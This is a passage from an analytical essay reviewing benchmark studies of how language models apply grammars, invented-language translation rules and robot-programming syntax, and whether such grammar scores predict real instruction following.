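GPT-5's mistakes also suggest that the difficulty lies in the dictionary. When the grammar had 8,037 rules, GPT-5 got about 123 of the 240 sentences wrong. Only 17 of those had all the right words in the wrong order. The rest had at least one wrong, missing or extra word.

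GPT-5's accuracy also fell with sentence length, from 95.0% at about 5 words to 73.4% at about 36. This doesn't have to mean that it lost track of the structure of long sentences. If it made mistakes at the same rate per word at every length, 95.0% at 5.5 words would become about 71% at 36.5 words. (At the lengths in between, it did a few points worse than this predicts.)

The number of rules still doesn't determine the score, so no single figure describes how large a grammar GPT-5 can handle. In a separate experiment on word order, which included the same pair of orders, GPT-5 scored 21.2% with 8,026 rules, less than half its 48.7% in the table. In the experiment that produced the 72.9% cited earlier for 10,000 rules, GPT-5-mini scored 68.3%, compared with 1.3% on a smaller grammar here. These gaps are far too large to be sampling error, and Petty, Goe and Linzen don't explain them. Perhaps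 the invented words were easier to tell apart in some experiments than in others.

### Word order and agreement

In the word-order experiment, the source language always used subject-verb-object order. The target language used the same order, a verb-final order like that of Basque, or the very rare object-verb-subject order. Averaged over seven grammar sizes, GPT-5 scored 70%, 69% and 69% respectively. Petty, Goe and Linzen conclude that word order makes no meaningful difference.

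That is true of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini but not of the weaker models. With 46 rules, GPT-5-nano translated 89.2% of sentences correctly when the word order stayed the same, 12.1% when the verb moved to the end, and 8.3% with the rarest order. It still chose the right set of words about 80% of the time in the two harder conditions, so most of its errors were in word order. The largest Gemma model fell from 37.1% to zero.

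Reordering is the part of this test that most resembles following a specification, because the model has to apply structural rules that contradict the order of the input. The two strongest models did this almost perfectly with small grammars, and their scores differed mainly on vocabulary.

Another experiment varied agreement, where a verb's ending depends on its subject, as in "I walk" and "she walks". Over the seven sizes, GPT-5 averaged 90% when neither language had such endings, 38% when only the source language or both languages had them, and 36% when only the target language did. Petty, Goe and Linzen call the target-only condition the hardest, but the two-point difference could easily be chance.

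The drop is suspiciously large. With 25 rules, GPT-5 fell from 99.6% to 40.0% when only the source language had endings, although it only had to translate several forms of a verb as one word. On the four smallest grammar sizes, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also had identical scores in two of the three conditions with endings. This close a match suggests a fault in the sentences or the scoring, although different models might misread the same rules. Some reference translations may depend on choices that the rules leave open. Agreement may well make translation harder, but this experiment doesn't reliably show by how much.

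### Unfamiliar scripts

Petty, Goe and Linzen also changed the script of the target language while keeping the structure of the grammar the same. GPT-5's scores in percent were:

| Target script | 46 rules | 8,026 rules | Average over seven sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 99.2 | 20.8 | 69 |
| Latin with accents | 98.3 | 22.9 | 69 |
| Cyrillic | 98.3 | 15.0 | 63 |
| Hebrew | 99.6 | 15.8 | 64 |
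| Hebrew with vowel points | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Hebrew writing normally leaves out most vowels, but it can show them with small marks called points around the letters. With these points, every model scored 0% at every grammar size and sentence length.

The grammars had the same structure, so trouble with the rules can't explain this. A model could find the right derivation and look up the right words but still write them incorrectly. Some of the errors were of this kind. In one translation into Cyrillic, a model put a letter from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, in the middle of a word.

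The zero may also come from how the answers were scored. A computer can store two marks on the same Hebrew letter in either order, and the result looks identical on screen. A program that compares the stored characters will treat the two versions as different words unless it first puts the marks in a standard order. Petty, Goe and Linzen don't mention doing this. GPT-5 got all but one of 240 sentences right in Hebrew without points and none right with them, which looks more like a scoring mismatch than a gradual loss of ability. This would be easy to check by standardising the order of the marks and scoring the answers again.

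Under either explanation, the 0% shows nothing about whether models can follow a grammar. A grammar test should therefore use characters that models can copy easily, unless the researcher wants to measure copying.

### Types of error and overlap scores

Because the vocabularies are known, a program can sort the mistakes by type. Petty, Goe and Linzen distinguish these types, and one translation can contain several:

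- a recall error, where the model uses a real word of the target language that doesn't belong in the sentence;
- a source word left untranslated;
- an omitted word;
- an invented word that is in neither vocabulary;
- characters from the wrong script;
- the right words in the wrong order;
- an English word, such as "the" in the middle of an invented sentence.

The first three were the most common for GPT-5. Invented words and wrong characters appeared mainly in the experiment with different scripts.

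Petty, Goe and Linzen also scored the translations with two standard overlap measures. BLEU counts the sequences of words that a translation shares with the reference, and chrF++ mainly counts shared sequences of characters. With a grammar of 8,037 rules, GPT-5 translated 48.7% of sentences correctly but scored 78.0 out of 100 on BLEU and 90.9 on chrF++. With the smallest grammar, GPT-5-nano translated only 4.6% of sentences correctly but scored 85.6 on chrF++. Even pointed Hebrew scored 49.6. The gap between overlap and accuracy often grew as the task became harder, which makes overlap scores less informative for difficult tasks.

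Exact matching penalizes long sentences. A model that gets each word right 96.5% of the time will translate only 49% of 20-word sentences perfectly. That may be good enough for a reader who wants the gist of a letter, but one wrong word can make a program or a legal form useless.

In the earlier experiments with Kalamang, grammatical explanations added almost no benefit beyond that of translated examples. Petty, Goe and Linzen gave GPT-5 no examples, and it still translated nearly every sentence correctly when the grammar was small, so models can translate from rules alone under favourable conditions. The researchers describe their results as an upper bound on one component of the real task. Every word in their languages has a direct counterpart, while a translator of a real language has to deal with ambiguity and missing equivalents.

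### Programs for a robot

An earlier section described how models judged robot programs. Those programs come from RoboGrid, the test by Li and colleagues. The robot moves around a grid, turns and picks up objects, and a program can repeat commands or make them depend on what the robot is holding. For each question, a generator makes a new programming language by choosing a style of punctuation and a set of keywords. In the harder setting, the keywords are meaningless strings such as "v_takv", which might stand for "repeat".

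The prompt gives the grammar of the language and asks the model for one of three things:

- to judge whether a program is valid;
- to write any program that takes the robot from a start state to a target state;
- to translate step-by-step English instructions into a program.

The English instructions come from templates and have as many levels of nesting as the correct program. A step might tell the robot to repeat the following (4 × 0) + 4 times: if it is holding a box but not a key, turn left.

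Li and colleagues check the resulting programs in three ways. They use a parser to check the syntax. They run the program to check whether the robot ends up in the same state as with the reference program. Finally, they compare the two programs' abstract syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program fit together but leave out keywords and punctuation. A program that passes the last check also passes the other two.

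They gave each model 200 sets of instructions nested up to ten levels deep, with meaningless keywords. These are the percentages that passed each check for six of the ten models:

| Model | Parses | Right final state | Right structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| GLM4.7 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
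| Mimo-V2-flash | 21.5 | 17.5 | 9.0 |

Invalid syntax was the main problem for nine of the ten models, which had more programs rejected by the parser than by the two later checks combined. GPT-5.2, for example, lost 62 points to invalid syntax and 28 to all other failures. Only GPT-5-mini fits Li and colleagues' summary that models often maintain the surface syntax but fail to preserve the structure.

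### What the checks miss

The check on the final state is too lenient in some cases. One of the ten-level programs that Li and colleagues print has its innermost commands inside a loop that runs zero times. A model could get those commands wrong without affecting the robot. The same is true of commands that depend on the robot holding an object it never picked up.

The check on structure can be too strict. In another printed example, the instructions call for (4 × 4) + 3 repetitions and the model writes 19. The robot does the same thing, but the program fails the check because its tree is different. The prompt told the model to match the structure of the instructions, so this is a deviation, but few users would mind. GPT-5-mini reached the right state in 121 cases and had the right structure in only 12 of them. Simplified arithmetic could account for much of that gap, but Li and colleagues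 don't report how often it occurred. DeepSeek-V3.2's true rate of correct programs is probably between its scores of 39.5% and 60.0%.

Models did much better when they could choose their own route to a target. DeepSeek-V3.2's programs all parsed, and 96.5% reached the target. Of GPT-5.2's programs, 95.5% parsed and 60.0% reached the target. But these targets often don't require nested code. In the printed example, the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north and must end at (0, 46) facing west. If north means increasing the second coordinate, a model can move forward 46 steps and turn left, which takes two statements and uses little of the grammar.

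### Judging programs and writing them

RoboGrid tests recognition and writing in the same languages, so the two can be compared. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 86.0% of programs correctly and GPT-5-mini 83.5%, compared with the 92.0% for Qwen3-235B and 75.0% for GPT-5.2 reported earlier. MiniMax M2.1 judged 41.0% correctly, which is worse than guessing, since half the programs were valid.

Across the ten models, accuracy at judging programs correlates at about 0.76 with the share of instructions for which the model wrote a program that parses, though with so few models the true relationship could be much weaker. Qwen3-235B judged programs most accurately, but 60% of the programs it wrote from instructions were invalid. A recognition score may therefore rank models in roughly the right order while greatly overstating how often they can write valid text.

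### Deeper nesting

To measure the effect of nesting, Li and colleagues tested one model, Mimo-V2-flash, at depths from 2 to 20:

| Maximum depth | Parses | Right structure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.0 | 39.0 |
| 10 | 21.5 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.5 |

Almost every program that parsed at depth 2 also had the right structure, but at depth 20 only one in twenty of those that parsed did. The model therefore got worse with depth both at writing valid code and at reproducing the nesting in valid code.

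Program length could explain part of this. The generator can put several statements at each level, so programs allowed to nest more deeply also tend to be longer. Li and colleagues don't compare programs of equal length at different depths, but they do show that branching matters. When every condition had an "otherwise" branch, the share of programs that parsed fell from 21.5% to 13.0%. When no condition had one, the share with the right structure rose from 9.0% to 15.0%.

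Reasoning before answering helped far more than examples did. At depth 2, 9.5% of programs parsed when the model had to answer immediately, compared with 42.0% when it could write a chain of thought. At depth 10, adding five worked examples to the prompt changed the share that parsed from 21.5% to 21.0%.

### Do models rely on familiar keywords?

Li and colleagues claim that the meaningless keywords show that models rely on familiar words, since a model that sees "loop" can guess what the keyword does without applying the grammar. This would matter for grammar tests because RELIC's symbols are meaningless, while most real specifications use ordinary words.

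The evidence in their paper is very thin. The only direct comparison is one ablation on Mimo-V2-flash, where natural keywords had these effects:

| Keywords | Parses | Right final state | Right structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless | 21.5 | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| Natural | 24.5 | 21.5 | 10.5 |

If each row comes from 200 programs, as in the main experiment, these differences amount to six, eight and three programs, all well within the range of chance. Changing the punctuation to Lisp's nested brackets had a larger effect, halving the share of programs with the right structure to 4.5%.

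Li and colleagues also cite a sharp drop across all models when keywords are meaningless, but their main results include no scores with natural keywords for comparison. Their experiment on depth also used only meaningless keywords.

The meaningless version still contains familiar words. Its grammar introduces keywords with lines such as `LOOP: "v_takv"`, so the model can infer what a keyword does from the name on the left. A model needs some clue like this to write working programs, because a context-free grammar defines which programs are valid but not what they do. Judging validity requires no such clue, so a researcher testing only that could rename everything.

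Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, avoid this problem by including the meaning of every symbol in the prompt as formal rules. They gave models programs in a small language resembling C, along with one worked example, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one version, they replaced the usual symbols with characters from Caucasian Albanian, an extinct script. In another, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtraction. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a range where two ways of writing the rules gave different results:

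| Model | Programs | Usual symbols | Meaningless symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Short | 99–100 | 94–100 | 97–98 |
| GPT-5-mini | Short | 99–100 | 94–99 | 79 |
| QwQ 32B | Short | 98 | 82–86 | 7–71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long | 69 | 47–49 | 26–39 |
| GPT-5-mini | Long | 51–55 | 23 | 14–17 |

The short programs have a median of 19 lines and the long ones 794. On short programs, meaningless symbols hardly affected the two stronger models. The effect was much larger on long programs, and swapped meanings usually lowered accuracy even more. A model that relied entirely on the rules in the prompt would be equally accurate on every version.

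Some of the drop on long programs may come from the script. Models split its rare characters into several tokens each, which roughly doubled the length of the long programs. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore chose meaningless symbols that are single tokens. They asked open models to decide whether a program was valid and, if not, which rule it broke. On short programs, accuracy fell by a median of 32 points with meaningless symbols and 19 with swapped ones, so splitting characters can't be the whole explanation. The strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, again lost little on short programs. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 98% with one way of writing the rules and from 98% to 88% with the other. On long programs it lost 21 and 33 points respectively.

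So Li and colleagues are probably right that many models rely on familiar symbols, especially when the models are weaker or the inputs are long, even though their own data don't show it. But the other two studies tested how models read programs, and writing them might be different. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests writing in five real but obscure programming languages. Models solved at most 11.2% of its 80 problems in those languages, compared with 100% in mainstream ones. The gap can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone, because some of these languages are deliberately awkward. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, so even simple programs become long and hard to follow.

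RoboGrid would be well suited to settling the question because its natural and meaningless versions have the same structure. Reliably detecting a four-point difference like the one in Mimo-V2-flash's final states would take roughly 1,500 programs in each version.

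## Whether grammar scores predict instruction following

Researchers want to use grammar tests to learn how models handle prompts that contain no grammar. This involves two claims. The first is that working with a grammar uses skills that ordinary instructions also require, such as looking up a rule that depends on another rule. The second is that models with higher grammar scores do better on real specifications. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. For example, accountants need arithmetic, but a multiplication test would be a poor way to choose between them, because nearly all would pass it and their costly mistakes have other causes.

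### RELIC and four other benchmarks

The most direct evidence that grammar scores predict instruction following comes from the journal version of RELIC. Petty and colleagues plot RELIC results against scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which test academic knowledge and reasoning, and on IFEval and IFEvalCode, which test instruction following in text and in code. They measure each model's RELIC performance by the length of the longest strings it can reliably classify above chance. They report that this length "broadly correlates" with scores on all four benchmarks, but give no correlation coefficients.

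The comparison was meant only to check that low RELIC scores don't just come from models misunderstanding an unfamiliar task. The paper's heading for that section, "RELIC Predicts Reasoning Performance", is a stronger claim than results from eight models can support.

A different measure could also have ranked the models differently. A model that classifies 55% of 20-token strings correctly gets the same credit for that length as one that classifies 95% correctly. On balanced accuracy, GPT-4.1 scored slightly below GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family.

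A bigger problem is that general ability could explain the correlation between RELIC and IFEval, since strong models tend to do better at almost everything. The eight models range from a one-billion-parameter Gemma to o3, and a long multiplication test would probably correlate with IFEval across them too. RELIC also correlates with MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which test knowledge and reasoning rather than how well models follow long specifications, as one would expect if general ability explained all the correlations.

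If grammar scores and instruction-following scores each correlate at 0.9 with general ability and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.96. Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes the models are independent, and five of them come from OpenAI.

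### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would test many more models and control for general ability. Let G be a model's grammar score, H its score on handbooks, and A its general ability. The partial correlation between G and H, with A held fixed, is

r(G,H | A) = (r(G,H) − r(G,A) r(H,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(H,A)²))

If grammar scores and handbook scores each correlate at 0.9 with ability and at 0.85 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for ability is only 0.04 / 0.19 = 0.21. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.4 with 80% power would take about 50 independent models, and more if many come from the same few developers.

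The handbook scores should come from tasks like those of Panavas and colleagues, with programs to check the results. The researchers would also need a good measure of general ability that combines several tests with short prompts. If that measure is noisy, controlling for it leaves some general ability in both the grammar and handbook scores, which makes grammars look more predictive than they are. A test of long multiplication would be a useful check. If its scores predict handbook scores as well as RELIC scores do, grammars have no special predictive value.

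It would be even better to change one ability and see whether the other changes too. Researchers could train one copy of a model on grammars, with rewards for correct answers, and another copy on multiplication for the same length of time, then test both on handbooks. The grammar training would have to work, which it did not in the attempt with the two Gemma models.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, ran an experiment that could serve as a model. They used reinforcement learning to train an eight-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, to satisfy constraints that a program can check. They then tested it on IFEval, on their own benchmark of 58 new kinds of constraint, IFBench, and on general benchmarks:

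| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

Instruction following improved a lot while knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same or fell slightly. Instruction following can therefore improve without gains in the other two, even though larger models are better at all three. Running RELIC on the model before and after this training would be an easy first test. If its grammar scores didn't change, that would be evidence against the claim that they predict instruction following.

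IFBench also weakens the existing comparison with IFEval. The two benchmarks share a format, but leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench when many models were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Some of the gap may exist because IFBench's constraints are harder, since keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas. Either way, IFEval scores are a poor guide to performance on other constraints, so a correlation with IFEval is weak evidence about how well models follow specifications in general.

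### Many instructions at once

RELIC scores fall as the number of rules grows. Scores on ordinary instructions also fall, but often for a different reason.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. Given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy fell in a straight line as the number of words grew, while o3 was almost perfect up to a critical number of words and then deteriorated quickly. On RELIC, by contrast, o3 lost roughly the same number of points each time the number of nonlexical rules doubled.

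Newer models are far better at including required words. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI models, repeated the test in 2026. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that current models included all 500 words, so the company built a list of 10,000. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the required words at nearly every list length up to 5,000, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed almost half when given 2,000.

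The title is too broad, and Arize partly admits this by calling the task a proxy. The words in the list don't depend on one another, and a model can work through them in order. They resemble lexical rules, which also had little effect on the better models' scores in RELIC.

Far fewer instructions can cause trouble if they are harder to satisfy. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints of 36 types, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs or making each sentence longer than the last. Programs checked every response. These are GPT-5.5's results on three tests, in percent:

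| Test | Instructions | Followed individually | All followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arize's word list | Up to 5,000 words to include | About 99 | Not reported |
| Vasileva | 1 to 12 mixed constraints | 79.8 | 64.2 |
| Mao and Chen | Constraints nested three levels deep | 66.9 | 35.3 |

GPT-5.5 did best on the prompts with the most instructions, so the number of rules does not limit its performance here. What the rules require and how they fit together matter more.

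Across all 15 models, Vasileva found that the average chance of satisfying any one of k constraints was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

This gives about 41% for eight constraints. Models satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs. When failures are independent, the chance of a perfect response is the product of the separate chances, so it falls quickly even if each constraint becomes only slightly harder. (The 5.7% is not simply 41% to the eighth power, which would be below 0.1%, because the averages mix strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones.)

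The chance of satisfying every constraint can fall steeply as constraints are added, even if none of them gets harder to follow. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o's success rate on 15 kinds of instruction, each given alone, ranged from 62% for one type of character count to 100% for adding a title. If these rates stayed the same in combination and failures were independent, GPT-4o would satisfy a typical set of ten only about a third of the time. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, none of the five models wrote an essay that followed all 80 rules. If failures were independent, a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in only 1.7% of attempts.

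By contrast, deriving a ten-token string in a RELIC grammar takes 19 steps whether the grammar has 50 rules or 500. Additional rules give the model more to search through without adding requirements to satisfy, so string length is the closer counterpart of Vasileva's k. Scores on both kinds of test fall as researchers add rules, but that is weak evidence of a shared cause.

### Evidence for a shared component

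The evidence is better that finding the relevant rules matters in both settings. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a test in which users state up to six formatting requirements at different points in a long conversation. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models followed by 22.3 points on average. The models had evidently lost track of many requirements that they were able to satisfy. The repetition may also remind models what matters, so easier retrieval may not account for all of the improvement.

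Kutomanov's experiment supports Petty and colleagues' view that the density of relevant information makes a prompt difficult. GPT-4o mini had to replace certain words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. It could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. This task is simpler than a grammar because no rule leads to another. GPT-4o mini is also an old model.

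Long written policies would be the best place to look for the same effects. AgentIF uses long system prompts from real applications, and according to Kutomanov's review, the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them. In AdvancedIF, GPT-5 satisfied every criterion in 77.9% of 1,645 dialogues written by experts. Grading may explain part of this difference, because AdvancedIF uses a model as judge. In *When Instructions Multiply*, by Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, a model judge passed 65.7% of responses to prompts with ten instructions, while a program passed only 21.3%.

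These tests don't show how accuracy changes with the number of rules in a policy, because longer policies usually have harder rules too. Kutomanov raises this objection to existing tests in general. A controlled test would add clauses to one handbook while keeping the task and the relevant clauses the same, and could then add the same number of clauses with cross-references. If the cross-references caused most of the drop in accuracy, as nonlexical rules do in RELIC, the component claim would be much better supported. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

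Instruction following may also not be a single ability, which would make it harder to predict from grammar scores. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided forbidden keywords 99.6% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 82.2%. But when asked to write within a particular range on a readability scale, the much smaller Llama succeeded 77.4% of the time and Claude 60.2%. A single grammar score can rank the two models in only one order, so it could not predict both results.

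### What a grammar leaves out

Some of the hardest parts of following a handbook have no counterpart in a grammar.

Following a handbook can require interpretation that following a formal grammar does not. If a handbook says that staff should answer complaints "promptly", a model has to decide whether that means within an hour or within a week. The model may also have to recognise that "line manager" in one section and "supervisor" in another refer to the same person. The rules of a grammar are unambiguous, and two symbols are the same only if they are written the same way.

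Production rules also can't conflict the way handbook clauses can, because two rules for the same nonterminal just give the model a choice. Conflicts are common when people combine instructions without checking them. Vasileva's program rejected about 32% of random sets of four constraints as incompatible, and about 98% of sets of twelve.

This helps explain why researchers disagree about what causes the decline. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes it to interference between instructions. In its example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, and obeying the one to answer in JSON (a structured data format) made it break four others. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, also found that tension between instructions contributes to the decline. Vasileva found almost no interference, but only after removing incompatible combinations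 of instructions, which real prompts may contain.

When instructions conflict, the writer or the reader has to decide which takes priority. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, by Han, Liu and colleagues, gives protecting secrets and respecting personal preferences as examples of demands that a model must balance over a conversation. A handbook might say that safety rules override sales targets, or leave the reader to work that out. RELIC doesn't rank its rules, so a model could give them all equal weight without lowering its score.

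Unlike many user requests, grammars also have no unstated purpose. Pyatkin and colleagues consider a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. Many models write a good recipe but repeat words, while models trained on constraints tend to follow the constraint but write a poor recipe. The user probably wants a usable recipe. The drop in Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score, from 33.5 to 21.3, suggests that following explicit rules better can make answers worse in other ways.

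In Arize's test, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to write a coherent report with 4,000 required terms and replied that it could not do so within practical limits. Arize counted this as a failure because the test only counts words, though a sensible employee might have given the same answer.

Finally, following a handbook takes background knowledge. To apply a rule that allows "reasonable travel expenses", the reader has to know roughly what a hotel costs and judge whether an unusual trip justifies paying more. Petty and colleagues use arbitrary tokens so that such knowledge can't help.

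Proponents can reply that the test is meant to leave these things out. Handbook tasks mix ambiguity, background knowledge and rule lookup, so researchers can't tell which of them caused a wrong answer. With a grammar, a researcher can change the number of rules and keep everything else fixed. Petty, Goe and Linzen say that their translation experiments isolate one skill.

Grammars isolate the skill of rule lookup, which makes them a good diagnostic tool provided that the skill works the same way in a real task. This doesn't show that grammar scores predict instruction following. If most failures with handbooks come from misplaced judgment or conflicts between rules, even a perfect measure of rule lookup will predict them badly.

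### Are grammar scores an upper bound?

Petty, Goe and Linzen claim that their results are an upper bound on one component of real translation, but this is true only under certain assumptions.

Let C be the event that a model applies the rules correctly. Applying the rules is necessary for success, on this view, so

P(success on a real text) ≤ P(C on a real text)

The experiment measures P(C on an invented text). For that to be an upper bound on real performance, one also needs

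P(C on a real text) ≤ P(C on an invented text)

The second inequality can fail if meaningful words help the model. Models in the code experiments often did better with familiar symbols than with meaningless ones, especially on long programs. A translator who forgets the word for "bread" can sometimes infer it from a related language or from the rest of the sentence. With a randomly generated vocabulary, the translator must find the entry in the grammar. Exact matching may also reject a translation that a reader of a real language would accept.

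In an extreme case from the translation experiment, GPT-5 scored zero with pointed Hebrew, but that score is not an upper bound on how well it can translate into real Hebrew.

Familiar words can also mislead a model. If a contract defines "week" as five working days, a model that relies on the ordinary meaning will do worse than it would with an invented word, much as models usually did worse with swapped symbols than with meaningless ones. A grammar score can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a model applies rules in ordinary language.

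### Models that can run code

A model that can run programs doesn't have to search through a grammar by hand. A complete CYK parser for RELIC's grammars takes about a dozen lines of Python:

```
def recognise(tokens, lexical, binary):
    n = len(tokens)
    table = {}
    for i, token in enumerate(tokens):
        table[i, i+1] = {A for A, t in lexical if t == token}
    for length in range(2, n+1):
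        for start in range(n-length+1):
            end = start+length
            table[start, end] = {
                A for A, B, C in binary
                for split in range(start+1, end)
                if B in table[start, split] and C in table[split, end]}
    return "S" in table[0, n]
```

The model would also have to put the grammar into the program. It can load the rules if they are in a file, but if they are only in the prompt, it has to copy up to about 1,000 of them, which might take around 10,000 tokens. A model that copies each rule correctly 99.99% of the time has about a 90% chance of copying all 1,000 without a mistake, and many mistakes would not affect the answer. The length of the string would hardly matter any more.

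A perfect score would then show that the model recognised a parsing problem, wrote or remembered a parser, and copied the rules accurately. These are useful abilities, but the test would no longer show whether the model can keep track of interdependent rules itself. The test would also stop distinguishing between good models, since one program solves every question.

Nobody appears to have published RELIC scores for models with a code interpreter, but there is evidence from other tasks. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) compared four ordinary models, each able to run code, with counterparts trained for long reasoning. The ordinary models matched or beat their counterparts across eight tasks, including instruction following and formal reasoning. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 68 of 100 mathematics questions correctly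 without an interpreter and 90 with one. The second run also used a higher effort setting, so the interpreter may not account for the whole improvement.

In *ReaComp* (2026), coding agents wrote reusable solvers for problems that require inferring a program from examples. The solvers then ran without any model, and seven of them together solved 91.3% of the problems in one comparison. Context-free parsing should be much easier to automate, since the method is in textbooks.

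Access to an interpreter doesn't guarantee success. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) tested three small models on a set of symbolic problems. With an interpreter, Qwen3-8B solved 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%.

Some researchers exclude tools for this reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* argues that programs for its puzzles are probably in models' training data, so allowing tools wouldn't show whether models can reason through the steps. It also asks how a model that can't carry out a procedure reliably could be expected to write complex code. Lawsen's experiment gives a partial answer, since models could write a short program for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle whose moves they couldn't list. Describing a procedure once is often easier than carrying out thousands of steps without a mistake.

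A test of how a model uses its prompt should exclude tools, but a test for choosing an office agent should allow them, because the agent will have them at work. However, an office agent's main difficulty with a handbook is usually turning English clauses into rules a program can check, rather than parsing. RELIC's rules are already in that form. If the grammar were written as an ordinary handbook, with definitions and exceptions spread over several sections, the task would still test instruction following even for a model with a code interpreter.

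### What a high or low score supports

A high score is most informative when the grammars are new, the negative strings are small edits of valid ones, and the model has no interpreter. Near-perfect accuracy with several hundred nonlexical rules would suggest that the model can find and combine many interdependent rules when they are stated exactly. If it then fails to follow a handbook of similar size, the cause is more likely a conflict between rules, an unclear clause or pressure from a user than the number of rules. The score would not justify letting the model apply the handbook unsupervised. High accuracy on the public RELIC-500 questions would be weaker evidence, because random negative strings are easy to reject and the questions may be in the training data.

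A low score is more worrying when the grammar is small, since ten rules and a five-token string require hardly any search. With 500 nonlexical rules and a 50-token string, a model may fail because the search is too long or because the model stops early. Neither implies that it would misapply a handbook that says which clause to use. If a model fails on a small grammar, a researcher should first check that it isn't answering "Yes" or "No" to everything, then give it the same rules in plain English. If it still fails, it probably can't be trusted with instructions that refer to one another, at least without tools.

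When a model has an interpreter, a high score is evidence that it can delegate exact rules to a program. The model's code can help explain a low score. If the model left out a rule when copying the grammar, that would be a retrieval failure, which could also happen with a handbook. If it tried to judge the string without running a program, it would have failed to recognise a problem it had the tools to solve.
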